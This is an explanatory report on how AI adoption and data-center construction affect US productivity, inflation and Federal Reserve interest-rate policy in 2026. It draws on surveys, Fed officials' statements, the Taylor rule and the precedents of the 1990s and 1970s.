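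In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of firms reported that AI had no impact on their sales per employee over the previous three years. The survey asked about sales per employee because few executives know the economist's definition of productivity. Bloom gives the average gain as 0.3 percent, or 0.1 percent a year. The Census Bureau's results on staffing are similar. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.3 percent of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change.

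The gain is smaller than one would expect from the hours of use. The American employees in Bloom's survey used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. If they were 30 percent more productive in those hours, they would produce about 1.4 percent more in a 40-hour week. They probably spend some of the saved time checking the results or doing work that doesn't increase sales.

The executives in Baslandze and colleagues' study were much more positive, crediting AI with raising productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. That figure is hard to accept for the economy as a whole, because AI would then account for most of the recent growth in US productivity, and Carollo and colleagues attribute that growth mainly to earlier causes. Baslandze and colleagues also found that measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

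Executives expect much more from AI in the next three years. In Bloom's survey, American executives predicted that it would raise their firms' productivity by 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percent a year, which would be a large addition to a national growth rate of about 2 percent. Hardly any of the gain can come from new users, because executives across the four countries expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69 to 75 percent. They are therefore predicting that firms already using AI will use it much better.

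Bloom argues that these executives are best placed to know, and have forecast their own sales and hiring fairly well a year ahead. But those were routine forecasts, and thousands of people may be making the same mistake about AI. Their employees expected a productivity gain of only 0.9 percent. Employees see the daily work more closely, but executives decide whether to reorganize it. Bloom leans slightly toward the executives, and gives AI about a fifty-fifty chance of reversing the long decline in productivity growth.

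### Andreessen's slow sectors

Andreessen, who is helping to write the task force's report, told the conference that the problem lay outside most firms' control. According to Brown, Andreessen divided the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow-changing ones, such as health care, education and housing. He said that regulation and weak competition keep new technology out of the slow industries, which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". These industries also account for some of the largest household expenses. Andreessen concluded that AI would destroy fewer jobs than people feared but that the economy "may just continue to stagnate".

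The argument depends on how much people spend in each sector. To a first approximation,

overall productivity growth = fast sector's share × its growth + slow sector's share × its growth.

If the fast sector accounts for 20 percent of spending and its productivity grows 10 percent a year, while the slow sector's grows 0.5 percent, total productivity growth is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 percent a year. The table shows how the total changes when only the spending shares change.

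| Fast sector's share of spending | Overall productivity growth |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.35% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1.45% |

As the fast sector becomes more productive, its share can shrink because its prices fall. Hospitals and schools must still raise pay to keep their staff, so their prices go up. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. If prices followed costs exactly and people kept buying the two sectors' products in the same proportions, the fast sector's share would drop from 20 to 10 percent in about nine years. But if cheaper software led people to buy much more of it, the share could rise to 30 percent.

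The slow sectors therefore matter more to total productivity growth than their own growth rates suggest. With the original shares, raising the slow sector's productivity growth by 1 percentage point adds as much to total growth as raising the fast sector's by 4 points.

Andreessen's arithmetic here is sound, but his case for blaming regulation is weaker. Health care doesn't lag in using AI. According to Kent Applied, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used it in early October, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. Finance is among the most heavily regulated industries, yet Bonney and colleagues list it among the sectors where more than half of very large firms use AI.

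Andreessen could fairly reply that rules limit output more than they limit the use of AI. A clinic can buy any software it likes, but state law still restricts who may prescribe drugs, and in many states a hospital needs permission to add beds. Housing is probably his best example, since zoning can still block an apartment building after AI has drawn up the plans. Education is a weaker example, because parents wouldn't accept that a kindergarten teacher with twice as many children is twice as productive, and repealing rules would not change that.

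### What the executives told Warsh

Levchin claims that Affirm's engineers are five times as productive and that new features cost 80 percent less. These are the same claim, because an engineer who works five times as fast needs a fifth of the time for each feature. The figure covers only software development, one of the tasks AI does best, and doesn't measure any effect on Affirm's lending or earnings.

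Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, has evidence based on customer counts rather than opinions about productivity. Collison said that the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year, an unprecedented increase in the company's 15 years. Some of the increase may come from Stripe taking business from competitors, and many of the new businesses may never hire anyone. But if new companies do replace old ones, surveys of existing firms will miss part of the change. Brown reports that startups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own. Like a manufacturer who built a new factory for electric motors, they have no older setup to replace.

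The transcription tools that Wexler described at Providence are used in one of Andreessen's slow sectors. Their effect on output depends on how doctors use the time they save. A doctor who used three saved hours to see six more patients would raise the hospital's output. Going home in time for dinner would also be a real benefit, and one doctor called the tools "life-changing", but the hospital would treat no more people. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume people use all the time they save productively.

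Company leaders have reasons to sound enthusiastic, and outsiders can't check most of what they say. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though the effect isn't clear in national data. The study covered 490,000 earnings calls, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026). Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity. The conference testimony is good evidence of what AI can do at a company determined to use it, but Affirm and Stripe are technology companies, and Bloom's typical firm is more like a retailer, a dentist or a school.

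### Signs that use is deepening

The share of firms using AI will become less informative as it rises, and the number of uses per firm would be a better measure. Adoption would clearly have deepened if the share of AI-using firms that confine it to three or fewer business functions fell from 57 percent to 30 percent. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents at smaller organizations who are expanding their use of agents is the figure to follow, because it stayed at 22 percent in a year when agents improved a great deal. Rising AI budgets at the median firm would also be a sign of deeper adoption, since the mean mostly reflects spending by a few very large firms.

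Broader use of AI would still need to change firms' results. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions performed better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on it. They also found that these firms were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI. Employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers accounted for how widely the firm used AI and how much it invested. Deeper adoption could therefore raise productivity and displace workers at the same time.

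The useful measures for the slow sectors would be patients treated per hour of medical work or homes completed per construction worker. If these began to rise steadily without a decline in quality, Andreessen's forecast of stagnation would look doubtful, whatever happened in software.

Official data on these questions will come slowly. The Census Bureau has asked its detailed questions about AI only twice, two years apart. Since 19 October it has also had to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence", which might confuse some of them even though the form explains the change. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, note that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. Bloom and his co-authors plan to put the same questions to executives every six months, so their survey may be the first to show whether the gains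 executives predicted are arriving.

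## Inflation from building data centers

Warsh did not mention inflation in his speech on 16 November, although many of his colleagues blame data center construction for rising prices. Rugaber noted that several of them had worried the week before about soaring demand for computer chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Slow adoption of AI would make this inflation last longer, because companies pay for a data center while they build it, but the rest of the economy becomes more productive only after firms learn to use AI well.

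### Demand first, supply later

The table shows five years of a hypothetical AI boom. Building data centers creates work for American construction crews and manufacturers. Shareholders who feel richer spend more, and so do people who expect AI to raise their incomes. The extra supply is the additional output the economy can produce because firms use AI. All figures are percentages of GDP, compared with an economy without the boom.

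| Year | Extra demand from building | Extra household spending | Extra supply from using AI | Demand minus supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In this example, AI succeeds, but demand exceeds supply for three years, which pushes inflation up. By the fifth year, supply exceeds demand, which pushes inflation down.

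The actual boom has probably raised total demand only modestly. Furman's simulation put the effect at about 0.6 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, including spending due to higher AI share prices. In the FRB/US experiment where productivity jumps by 1 percent, inflation changes by only 0.2 percentage points with an output gap of 0.8 percent, and part of that change comes from lower costs. On that basis, 0.6 percent of extra demand would add less than 0.2 points to inflation.

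Shortages of particular goods can add more to inflation. Chipmakers need years to build a factory, so when data centers buy up memory chips, laptop makers have to pay more for the rest, and laptop prices rise. The average price rises too, because restaurants and landlords seldom cut prices when people have less money left after buying a laptop. In theory, if other prices fell enough, overall inflation would stay unchanged.

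### How Warsh's argument changed

Before he became chairman, Warsh expected AI to lower inflation. 杨宸's *AI加剧美国通胀？* (2026) reports that he described it in a November 2025 article as an important force holding prices down, because it would raise productivity. If pay rises by 3.5 percent a year and output per hour by 1.5 percent, the labor cost of each unit rises by about 2 percent. If AI lifts productivity growth to 2.5 percent, that cost rises by only 1 percent. Firms can then protect their profits with smaller price increases, and the FOMC can keep interest rates lower than it otherwise would. Saphir and Schneider call this "a free ride of sorts" for central bankers.

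In July Warsh was still telling Congress that workers could expect gains from AI. But the Fed's semiannual Monetary Policy Report to Congress listed demand for high-tech products that support AI among the causes of higher prices.

By late August, Warsh was asking questions about productivity instead of making promises. In his Jackson Hole speech, he asked whether AI would cause a significant and lasting rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he’s thinking*, also quotes him saying that the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices". Before the speech, Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, said the worst outcome would be another speech about the "productivity pixie".

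Warsh told an International Monetary Fund conference in Bangkok on 16 October that central bankers had "got to recognize this as a shock", according to ABC News. He said AI was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", though he still expected it to create wealth eventually, after a "very bumpy" path. On 28 October he said it was an open question whether AI would make stable prices harder or easier to achieve over the next several years.

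Warsh has therefore kept his original argument but no longer says when it will apply. His silence in November does not necessarily mean that he had returned to his earlier view, because he also avoided discussing the latest inflation figures and the FOMC's next decision, as he usually does. But a scenario for interest rates needs a path for inflation, and his Bangkok remarks imply that even the boom with shared gains could begin with prices rising too fast.

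### Inflation in late 2026

The Fed's 2 percent inflation target refers to the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). That index rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October, up from 3.6 percent in the year to September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, rose from 3.1 to 3.3 percent. The overall rate was the highest in five months, according to Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026).

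The Bureau of Economic Analysis changed its method of measuring inflation at the end of September, so comparisons with older reports can mislead. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for that month give staff estimates of August core inflation as 3.4 percent by the old method and 3.2 percent by the new one. Comparing October's 3.3 percent with the 3.4 percent reported for May would therefore wrongly suggest that inflation had slowed.

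The better-known consumer price index (CPI) has no official annual rate for October, because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October 2025. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist, estimates the rate at 4 percent overall and 2.8 percent for core prices (Rugaber 2026, *Inflation runs hotter than expected*). Part of the gap between the core PCE and core CPI rates comes from AI. PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories* explains that technology has a larger weight in the PCE index, which the Fed targets, than in the CPI, so the same rise in the price of a memory card adds more to PCE inflation.

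AI is one of several causes of the rise in inflation. Gasoline cost 37 percent more in October than a year earlier, mostly because of the war with Iran, and firms were still passing on the cost of tariffs. In September the Board staff attributed the rise mostly to tariffs, energy and other input costs, and higher prices for technology goods "associated with the AI buildout".

### Which prices are rising, and by how much

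Memory chips are the clearest case of this inflation. JPMorgan economists estimated that some kinds would cost up to five times their 2024 price by the end of 2026 (Rugaber, 2026, *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*). In June, Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent, and one MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999. Computer prices in the CPI, which had fallen for years, rose by nearly 10 percent in the year to September and another 0.5 percent in October. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

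The Minneapolis Fed tracked a wider group of goods, video and information processing equipment. Their prices rose by 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026, mainly because of demand from AI, and they make up 2.4 percent of the core PCE index. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about 0.3 percentage points to core inflation. From 2015 to 2019, these prices fell by 6.5 percent a year, which lowered core inflation by about 0.16 points. The category's contribution is therefore about 0.45 points higher than it was in those years. MPR News (2026) quotes one of the bank's economists as saying that the category adds about 0.4 points, roughly as much as tariffs. That figure seems to include the loss of the usual price declines.

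Goldman Sachs reached a similar total in October by adding up separate channels, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026).

| Channel | Approximate addition to core PCE inflation |
|---|---|
| Software and accessories | 0.20 points |
| Computers and other consumer electronics (over the next year) | 0.15 points |
| Electricity used by data centers | 0.05 to 0.10 points |
| Industrial metals | 0.05 points |

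Software is the largest item and the most doubtful. Goldman thinks most of the software figure comes from a flaw in measurement. Dolan's *AI frenzy stokes inflation heat too* reports that a Fed paper co-written by Stephen Miran, then a governor who favored low interest rates, raised a similar suspicion. Between November and March, core goods prices rose at an annual rate of 5.5 percent, and software and accessories accounted for more than half of that. The category combines programs with products such as memory cards, and its index has closely followed memory prices. If households spend most of this money on subscriptions whose prices have barely moved, the index greatly overstates the increase in what they pay.

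Without software, Goldman's total would be 0.25 to 0.30 points. Even the full 0.45 points is only about a third of the 1.3 points by which core inflation exceeded the target in October.

### Will it fade or spread?

Goldman expects AI's contribution to inflation to peak at about 0.5 points at the end of 2026 and to fall to 0.1 a year later. Inflation measures how fast prices rise, so a good can remain expensive without adding to it. If the price of a memory chip rises from $100 to $400 and stays there, the increase adds to annual inflation for only a year.

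Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, is less confident. He said in October that he was worried about data center costs spreading to unrelated industries, which would look like an economy with too much demand overall. Several officials at the FOMC's October meeting thought this was already happening. They saw price pressure "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction", according to minutes quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*.

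Broader evidence partly supports both views. In a model by four Fed economists, quoted in Heidelberger (2026), *Relatively Untariffed AI Inputs Saved US Economy from Tariff Drag*, tariffs alone would have cut GDP by about 0.7 percent and raised inflation by 0.7 percentage points. The investment boom made up for the lost growth and added only modestly to prices. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates*, the bank's adviser Alisdair McKay calculates that the five largest data center investors could soon account for about 20 percent of private investment. Yet the article finds little effect on total investment. Other kinds of investment have been weak, possibly in part because of AI companies. Treasury yields rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the July and September meetings, and some market commentators partly blamed AI borrowers for increasing competition for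 capital. More expensive loans discourage people from building houses and offices, which frees some workers and materials for data centers.

But inflation would be too high even without the effects of computers and tariffs. In August the Minneapolis Fed estimated that core inflation would be about 1 percentage point above target without tariffs. If that includes the 0.4 points from electronics, about 0.6 points come from something else.

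There is also some evidence that productivity growth restrains prices, the mechanism behind Warsh's original argument. Economists at the Boston Fed found that the industries whose costs tariffs raised most in 2025 also had faster productivity growth, which helped them avoid larger price increases. Firms in those industries kept output steady with fewer hours of work. According to Reuters' *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact* (2026), the economists concluded that productivity gains should have left inflation closer to 2 percent, so other and possibly more lasting causes must have pushed it up. The study doesn't show that AI caused the productivity growth.

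### What the FOMC did in the autumn

In July the FOMC left the policy rate unchanged. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, objected and wanted an increase because of the Iran war and tariffs. In September the committee voted unanimously to raise the rate by a quarter point, the first increase since 2023, and most officials expected another before the end of the year, according to *Fed minutes show most officials expected another rate hike before year's end* (Barrett, 2026). On 28 October it kept the rate between 3.75 and 4 percent. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for a higher rate.

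Cook's vote is consistent with her warning that lower rates may not help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Unemployment was also only 4.1 percent in October.

The minutes of the October meeting show that nearly all officials expected a quarter-point increase in December. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that two were open to raising the rate by half a point instead. One was Governor Christopher Waller, who said core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5 percent over the previous three months. He was most concerned that businesses had come to believe customers would accept price increases of about 3 percent. After the October inflation figures, investors expected a quarter-point rise at the 8–9 December meeting and another in January.

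*Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reports that officials increasingly treat the boom as a lasting source of inflation. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in the summer that the FOMC should not ignore AI demand if it kept outrunning supply and raised inflation. Jefferson has said that AI is raising demand now and may ease prices later. Miran's doubts about the software figures are the best argument for a smaller response, since the FOMC can't fix a measurement error. Nobody at the Fed seems to dispute that the buildout has raised some prices, but officials disagree about how long this will last and how much of the measured increase is real.

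Higher rates may do little to slow the buildout. Donovan calls AI demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach" and says that offsetting it would require "near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that respond to Fed action". If investors in Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus want a return of 11 percent a year instead of 10, the campus has to earn only about 3 percent more, because most of what it earns goes to replacing equipment that wears out in five years. By comparison, when the rate on a 30-year mortgage rises from 6 to 7 percent, the monthly payment goes up by 11 percent.

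Higher rates could still stop the boom by bringing down share prices, but that would risk the slump in Warsh's third scenario. Voters may slow construction more directly. In November's elections, measures restricting data centers passed in 44 places, by one consulting firm's count. Fewer new data centers would reduce demand for copper and electricity, but they would also make computing power scarcer, which could delay the productivity gains that are supposed to bring prices down.

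### Signs that supply is catching up

Computer prices should show the change early. If chipmakers catch up with demand, prices for video and information processing equipment will stop rising and then fall again at something like their old rate of 6.5 percent a year. If AI is still adding 0.4 or 0.5 points to core inflation at the end of 2027, either the shortages will have lasted longer than Goldman expected or the costs will have spread.

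Electricity inflation may take longer to ease, because power plants and transmission lines are slow to build. Electricity prices rose 0.9 percent in October alone. If price increases slowed in regions with many data centers while the centers' power use kept growing, that would suggest new supply was arriving.

Productivity gains from using AI would appear in the labor cost of each unit of output. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by about 4.5 percent and productivity by 2.1 percent, so unit labor cost rose by about 2.4 percent. With the same pay increases and productivity growth of 3 percent, it would rise by 1.5 percent. Core inflation should then slow in services such as insurance and accounting, which use few memory chips but can use AI heavily.

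Memory prices could fall either because supply has caught up or because technology companies have canceled their data centers. If chipmakers sell more memory at lower prices, supply has probably caught up, but if sales fall too, the investment boom is probably ending.

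## Setting interest rates before the outcome is known

When the FOMC meets on 8 and 9 December, it will know how fast prices rose in October, but not whether AI will raise productivity permanently or whether investors will lose confidence in AI. A change in the policy rate takes a year or more to have most of its effect on inflation, so the committee can't wait to find out before setting rates.

### Why a lasting boom tends to raise interest rates

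The neutral rate, which economists write as r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If r* is 1 percent and inflation is 2 percent, a policy rate of 3 percent is neutral. If r* then rises to 2 percent, a 3 percent policy rate starts to stimulate spending, even though the FOMC hasn't changed it.

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, explained in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026) why a long productivity boom would have this effect. Households that expect higher incomes want to spend some of the money now, so they borrow more or save less. Firms want to invest more because new equipment will earn more. With more borrowing and less saving, interest rates have to rise to bring the two into balance. A common textbook version is

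r* = impatience + σ × expected growth in consumption per person.

Impatience is the interest rate people would want for postponing their spending even if their incomes never grew. The higher σ is, the more people dislike uneven spending over time. If σ is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises r* by 1 percentage point.

Barr concluded in February that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He had raised his long-run estimate of r* modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity.

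### The case for lower rates

The formula for r* depends on future growth, so a one-time rise in the level of productivity doesn't raise r* and may even allow the FOMC to cut rates. Musalem thinks the productivity gains since the pandemic are unlikely to be very persistent, because they came largely from automation and new equipment.

AI could also lower r* by shifting income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more. If 3 percent of GDP moved from households that save 5 cents of each extra dollar to households that save 40 cents, saving would rise by about 1 percent of GDP, enough to pay for most of the recent increase in data center spending. These saving rates are invented, but labor's share of income has been falling, so the effect could be substantial.

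Before he became chairman, Warsh based his case for cutting interest rates on lower costs. Commerzbank doubted that lower costs could justify large cuts with inflation around 3 percent and unemployment fairly low, FXStreet (2026) reported in February.

Warsh's original argument and his colleagues' view differ mainly on timing. If people were slow to recognize a lasting acceleration in productivity, as in Williams's account, the FOMC could keep rates fairly low for a few years. But people have noticed AI before it has done much for national productivity. Musalem compares its promise to a "news shock", in which good news about the future raises spending today. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), business leaders take an AI productivity surge for granted more widely than they ever did the 1990s boom. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed has used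 this kind of reasoning to argue that a boom could require higher rates.

Some people also argue that low interest rates would speed up investment in AI and bring its productivity gains sooner. Musalem replies that this requires faith in both the technology and the Fed's power to influence it. If the public came to doubt that inflation would return to 2 percent, lenders would demand higher long-term rates, and investment would fall. The argument for low rates is especially weak for data centers, because their owners must earn back the cost of short-lived chips whatever the interest rate.

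### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed a formula that roughly described how the Fed had been setting the policy rate:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap.

Inflation appears twice in the formula, so a 1-point rise in inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points. The extra half point makes borrowing more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. The inputs in the table are invented, and all figures are percentages.

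| Situation | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom with shared gains | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Displacement, if the extra unemployment is slack | 2 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Displacement, if the extra unemployment is structural | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bust | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Inflation from building data centers | 1 | 3.5 | +1 | 5.75 |

For the buildout, the rule gives 5.75 percent (1 + 3.5 + 0.75 + 0.5). In an ordinary economy with r* at 1, inflation at 2 and no output gap, it gives 3 percent. The boom with shared gains therefore has a policy rate 1 point higher than normal, even though inflation is on target.

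The two displacement rows describe the same job losses but differ by a full percentage point, depending on the answer to Lisa Cook's question of whether the unemployed are slack or lack the skills for the available jobs.

If the output gap doesn't change, Warsh's original argument works under the formula only when inflation falls by more than two-thirds of a point for every point that r* rises. Suppose AI raises r* from 1 to 2 percent while bringing inflation down from 3.3 percent, the core rate in October, to 2 percent. With no output gap, the rate the rule prescribes falls by almost a point, from 4.95 to 4 percent. But the actual policy rate is already between 3.75 and 4 percent, so even this outcome would give little reason to cut it.

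The FOMC doesn't follow any formula mechanically. Tariffs and the war with Iran have raised prices in ways that may fade, and a committee that disregarded those increases would choose a lower rate than 4.95 percent. Any error in r* also changes the formula's rate by the same amount, and nobody can measure r* directly.

### Greenspan and the 1990s

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006 and died in June 2026, is the most famous example of a central banker who spotted a productivity boom early. In September 1996 the policy rate was 5.25 percent and unemployment was 5.2 percent, low enough to worry many of his colleagues. Official figures showed little improvement in productivity. Mary Daly, who joined the San Francisco Fed in that period, recalls in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that standard models suggested raising rates before the economy overheated. Eight of the twelve Reserve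 Banks had asked for an increase in the discount rate, which the Fed charges on its loans to banks.

At the FOMC's meeting on 24 September, Greenspan argued that the productivity figures were too low. Companies were spending heavily on computers and reporting good profits, which seemed inconsistent with stagnant productivity. If hourly pay rises by 3.5 percent and productivity by 0.5 percent, the labor cost of each unit rises by 3 percent. If firms then raise prices by only 2 percent, their profit margins should shrink. But margins were growing, so some of the data had to be wrong.

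Two Board economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, helped locate the problem by separating corporations from other businesses. They found that the official data implied that productivity had fallen for years in much of the service sector, which was implausible for businesses that were making money. Inaccurate price indexes were a likely cause. If a firm's revenue grows by 5 percent and its prices rise by 2 percent, it has produced about 3 percent more. If statisticians put the price increase at 4 percent, they record only 1 percent more output, and productivity appears to stagnate.

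Greenspan had another reason for patience. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom*, he thought workers feared losing their jobs to automation, so they were not pressing for large raises. He therefore believed, contrary to the staff's estimates, that unemployment could fall further without raising inflation. He persuaded the committee to keep the rate at 5.25 percent.

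Events supported him. The FOMC raised the rate by a quarter point in March 1997 and held it there until the autumn of 1998. Unemployment fell to 4 percent by the end of 1999, while core consumer price inflation declined from around 3 percent toward 2. Revised data later showed that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026), Klein puts growth in output per hour at 3.6 percent a year over roughly eight years, up from 1.7 percent before. Output per hour rose to 14 percent above its earlier trend.

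Some of Greenspan's colleagues stressed a different consequence of the boom. Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, argued that a sustained rise in productivity growth required higher real interest rates, as Wolman (2026) recounts in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*. Governor Laurence Meyer also emphasized this effect. Broaddus got part of what he wanted without a vote, because the policy rate stayed above 5 percent while inflation fell, which raised the inflation-adjusted rate above 3 percent.

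The FOMC cut rates in 1998, but only because the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, after crises in Asia and Russia, threatened the financial system. Between June 1999 and May 2000, it raised its policy rate in six steps from 4.75 to 6.5 percent. By then the Board's staff had also modeled the boom's effect on demand. Williams notes that in their simulations for the February 2000 meeting, demand at first grew more than supply, so real rates had to rise sooner than they would have without the faster productivity growth.

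### How good a precedent is it?

Officials in the Trump administration cite Greenspan's record as a reason to keep rates lower in the age of AI, according to Axios. His record supports a narrower claim, because he resisted raising rates but did not cut them in response to productivity growth. The real policy rate, adjusted using October's core inflation, is now only about half a percent. Klein concludes that if a sustained boom is coming, the experience of the 1990s suggests that real rates are too low.

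Greenspan was also lucky. Daly mentions deregulation, globalization and stable food and energy prices. Musalem adds shrinking budget deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War, and an Asian recession that made commodities cheaper. He says such forces are now absent or have reversed.

The most important difference between 1996 and 2026 is the evidence from inflation. In 1996 inflation was lower than the staff's models predicted, and hidden productivity growth could explain the gap. In 2026 inflation is well above target. AI may still be holding down some prices, with tariffs and expensive oil masking the effect, but the FOMC has no comparable puzzle that only faster productivity growth would solve.

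### The opposite mistake in the 1970s

In the 1970s the Fed overestimated how much the economy could produce. Productivity growth had slowed, but policymakers kept expecting nearly the old pace. So they thought the economy had idle capacity when it had little or none, and they blamed inflation on oil prices and other causes outside their control.

Under the Taylor rule, if officials believe the output gap is −5 percent when it is really zero, they set the policy rate 2.5 percentage points too low. The economist Athanasios Orphanides later collected the estimates that policymakers had at the time. He found that a Taylor rule using those estimates would have produced interest rates close to the ones the Fed actually set, so following the rule would not by itself have prevented the errors caused by bad estimates of potential output.

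Inflation reached nearly 15 percent in early 1980. Paul Volcker, Fed chairman since 1979, let the policy rate rise to almost 20 percent, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982. Musalem points out that nominal rates stayed high long after inflation began to fall, because the public no longer trusted the Fed to control inflation.

Policymakers in the 1970s could have learned from their forecasting errors. Inflation kept turning out higher than they expected, which was a sign that they had overestimated potential output. In the late 1990s, it kept turning out lower than expected. The errors in 2026 look more like those of the 1970s, although oil makes them harder to interpret, as it did in 1973.

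Today's officials are more cautious about productivity. St. Louis Fed staff estimated only a 25 percent probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. Growth has been stronger since, so a new estimate might be higher.

### Ways to choose under uncertainty

One method is to give each scenario a probability and average the results. Suppose the FOMC assigns 30 percent to the boom with shared gains, 20 percent to displacement, 20 percent to a bust and 30 percent to inflation from the buildout. These probabilities are invented, like the other inputs. Using 3.5 percent for displacement, halfway between its two readings, the average policy rate is about 3.7 percent. If the committee moves just 10 percentage points of probability from the buildout to the bust, the average falls to about 3.1 percent, a drop equal to about two ordinary rate cuts.

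Another weakness of averaging is that the rates apply at different dates. The rule gives 0.25 percent in a bust because inflation would have fallen by then and output would be far below potential, neither of which has happened yet. Cutting now to prepare for a bust would add to inflation that is already too high. The FOMC meets eight times a year, so it can respond once a slump begins.

A committee that distrusts probabilities can instead look for a policy that does tolerably well in every scenario. If the harm grows with the distance from the right rate, the safest choice is 3 percent, halfway between the extremes of 0.25 and 5.75 percent. This limits the worst error, but it makes the choice depend entirely on the two most extreme scenarios. If the staff replaced the buildout scenario with one that needed a policy rate of 8 percent, the safest choice would rise to about 4.1 percent, so whoever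 wrote the scenarios would in effect be setting interest rates.

Another approach is to rely less on quantities that nobody can observe. Williams said in May that robust policies are especially attractive when shifts in productivity are rare and hard to identify. In earlier work he and Orphanides studied rules that tell the FOMC how much to change the policy rate and don't need an estimate of r*. A simple example, with weights chosen for illustration, is

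yearly change in policy rate = 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − 0.5 × yearly change in unemployment.

Suppose AI displaces workers and unemployment rises from 4.1 to 5.6 percent in a year, then stays there, with inflation at 2 percent. Under this rule, the FOMC cuts its rate by 0.75 points and then stops. The cut helps the economy through the layoffs, and the FOMC doesn't spend years trying to restore a level of unemployment that may no longer be possible. The drawback is a weak response to a severe slump. If unemployment rises by 3 points and inflation is 1.5 percent, the rule cuts the rate by only 1.75 points, whereas the Taylor rule in the table puts it near zero.

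The committee can also wait for more data, as Cook favored in May. She wanted to hold rates steady but was prepared to raise them "if the expected disinflation does not appear in a timely manner" or cut them if the labor market deteriorated. Inflation did not improve, and in October she voted for a higher rate. Waiting worked reasonably well here because Cook had said in advance what would change her mind, and inflation data arrive every month.

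Changes in trend productivity growth take much longer to detect. Williams describes a standard statistical filter that revises its estimate of the trend by a small part of each surprise. Its estimates have closely matched those of professional forecasters, including in the two decades since economists developed it. Suppose the true trend jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent and observers close 15 percent of the remaining gap each year. They would estimate the trend at about 2.1 percent after three years and 2.3 percent after five. If the FOMC waited those five years to be more certain, it would make about 40 interest rate decisions in the meantime.

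Musalem would therefore act against inflation now and cut rates later if the productivity gains arrive. If AI falls short, this plan limits the damage by keeping inflation from becoming entrenched. If the gains do arrive, output and employment will be lower than they could have been until the FOMC cuts rates. The plan would have been a poor choice in September 1996, because inflation was under control. Musalem has the better argument now, with inflation above target for more than five years and unemployment at 4.1 percent.

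### Daly's search for early signs

Daly accepts that national statistics will be late and suggests looking for evidence elsewhere. In February she said that Greenspan's innovation "wasn't looking at more data; it was looking at the right data". Executives told him about retailers that used software to keep less stock in warehouses, trucking companies that used GPS to avoid driving empty, and manufacturers that used computer-aided design to customize products with less waste.

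The San Francisco Fed's staff visited factories and asked the same questions. They found many examples of savings, but Daly gives more weight to their observation that firms had begun to ask how to redesign their whole way of working around computers. Daly thinks the financial firms that now use AI on loan applications have not yet gone that far.

By 12 November, Daly was describing "a technology-driven growth boom" in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (2026). She also showed that ten-year average productivity growth did not yet look like it did in the electrification era.

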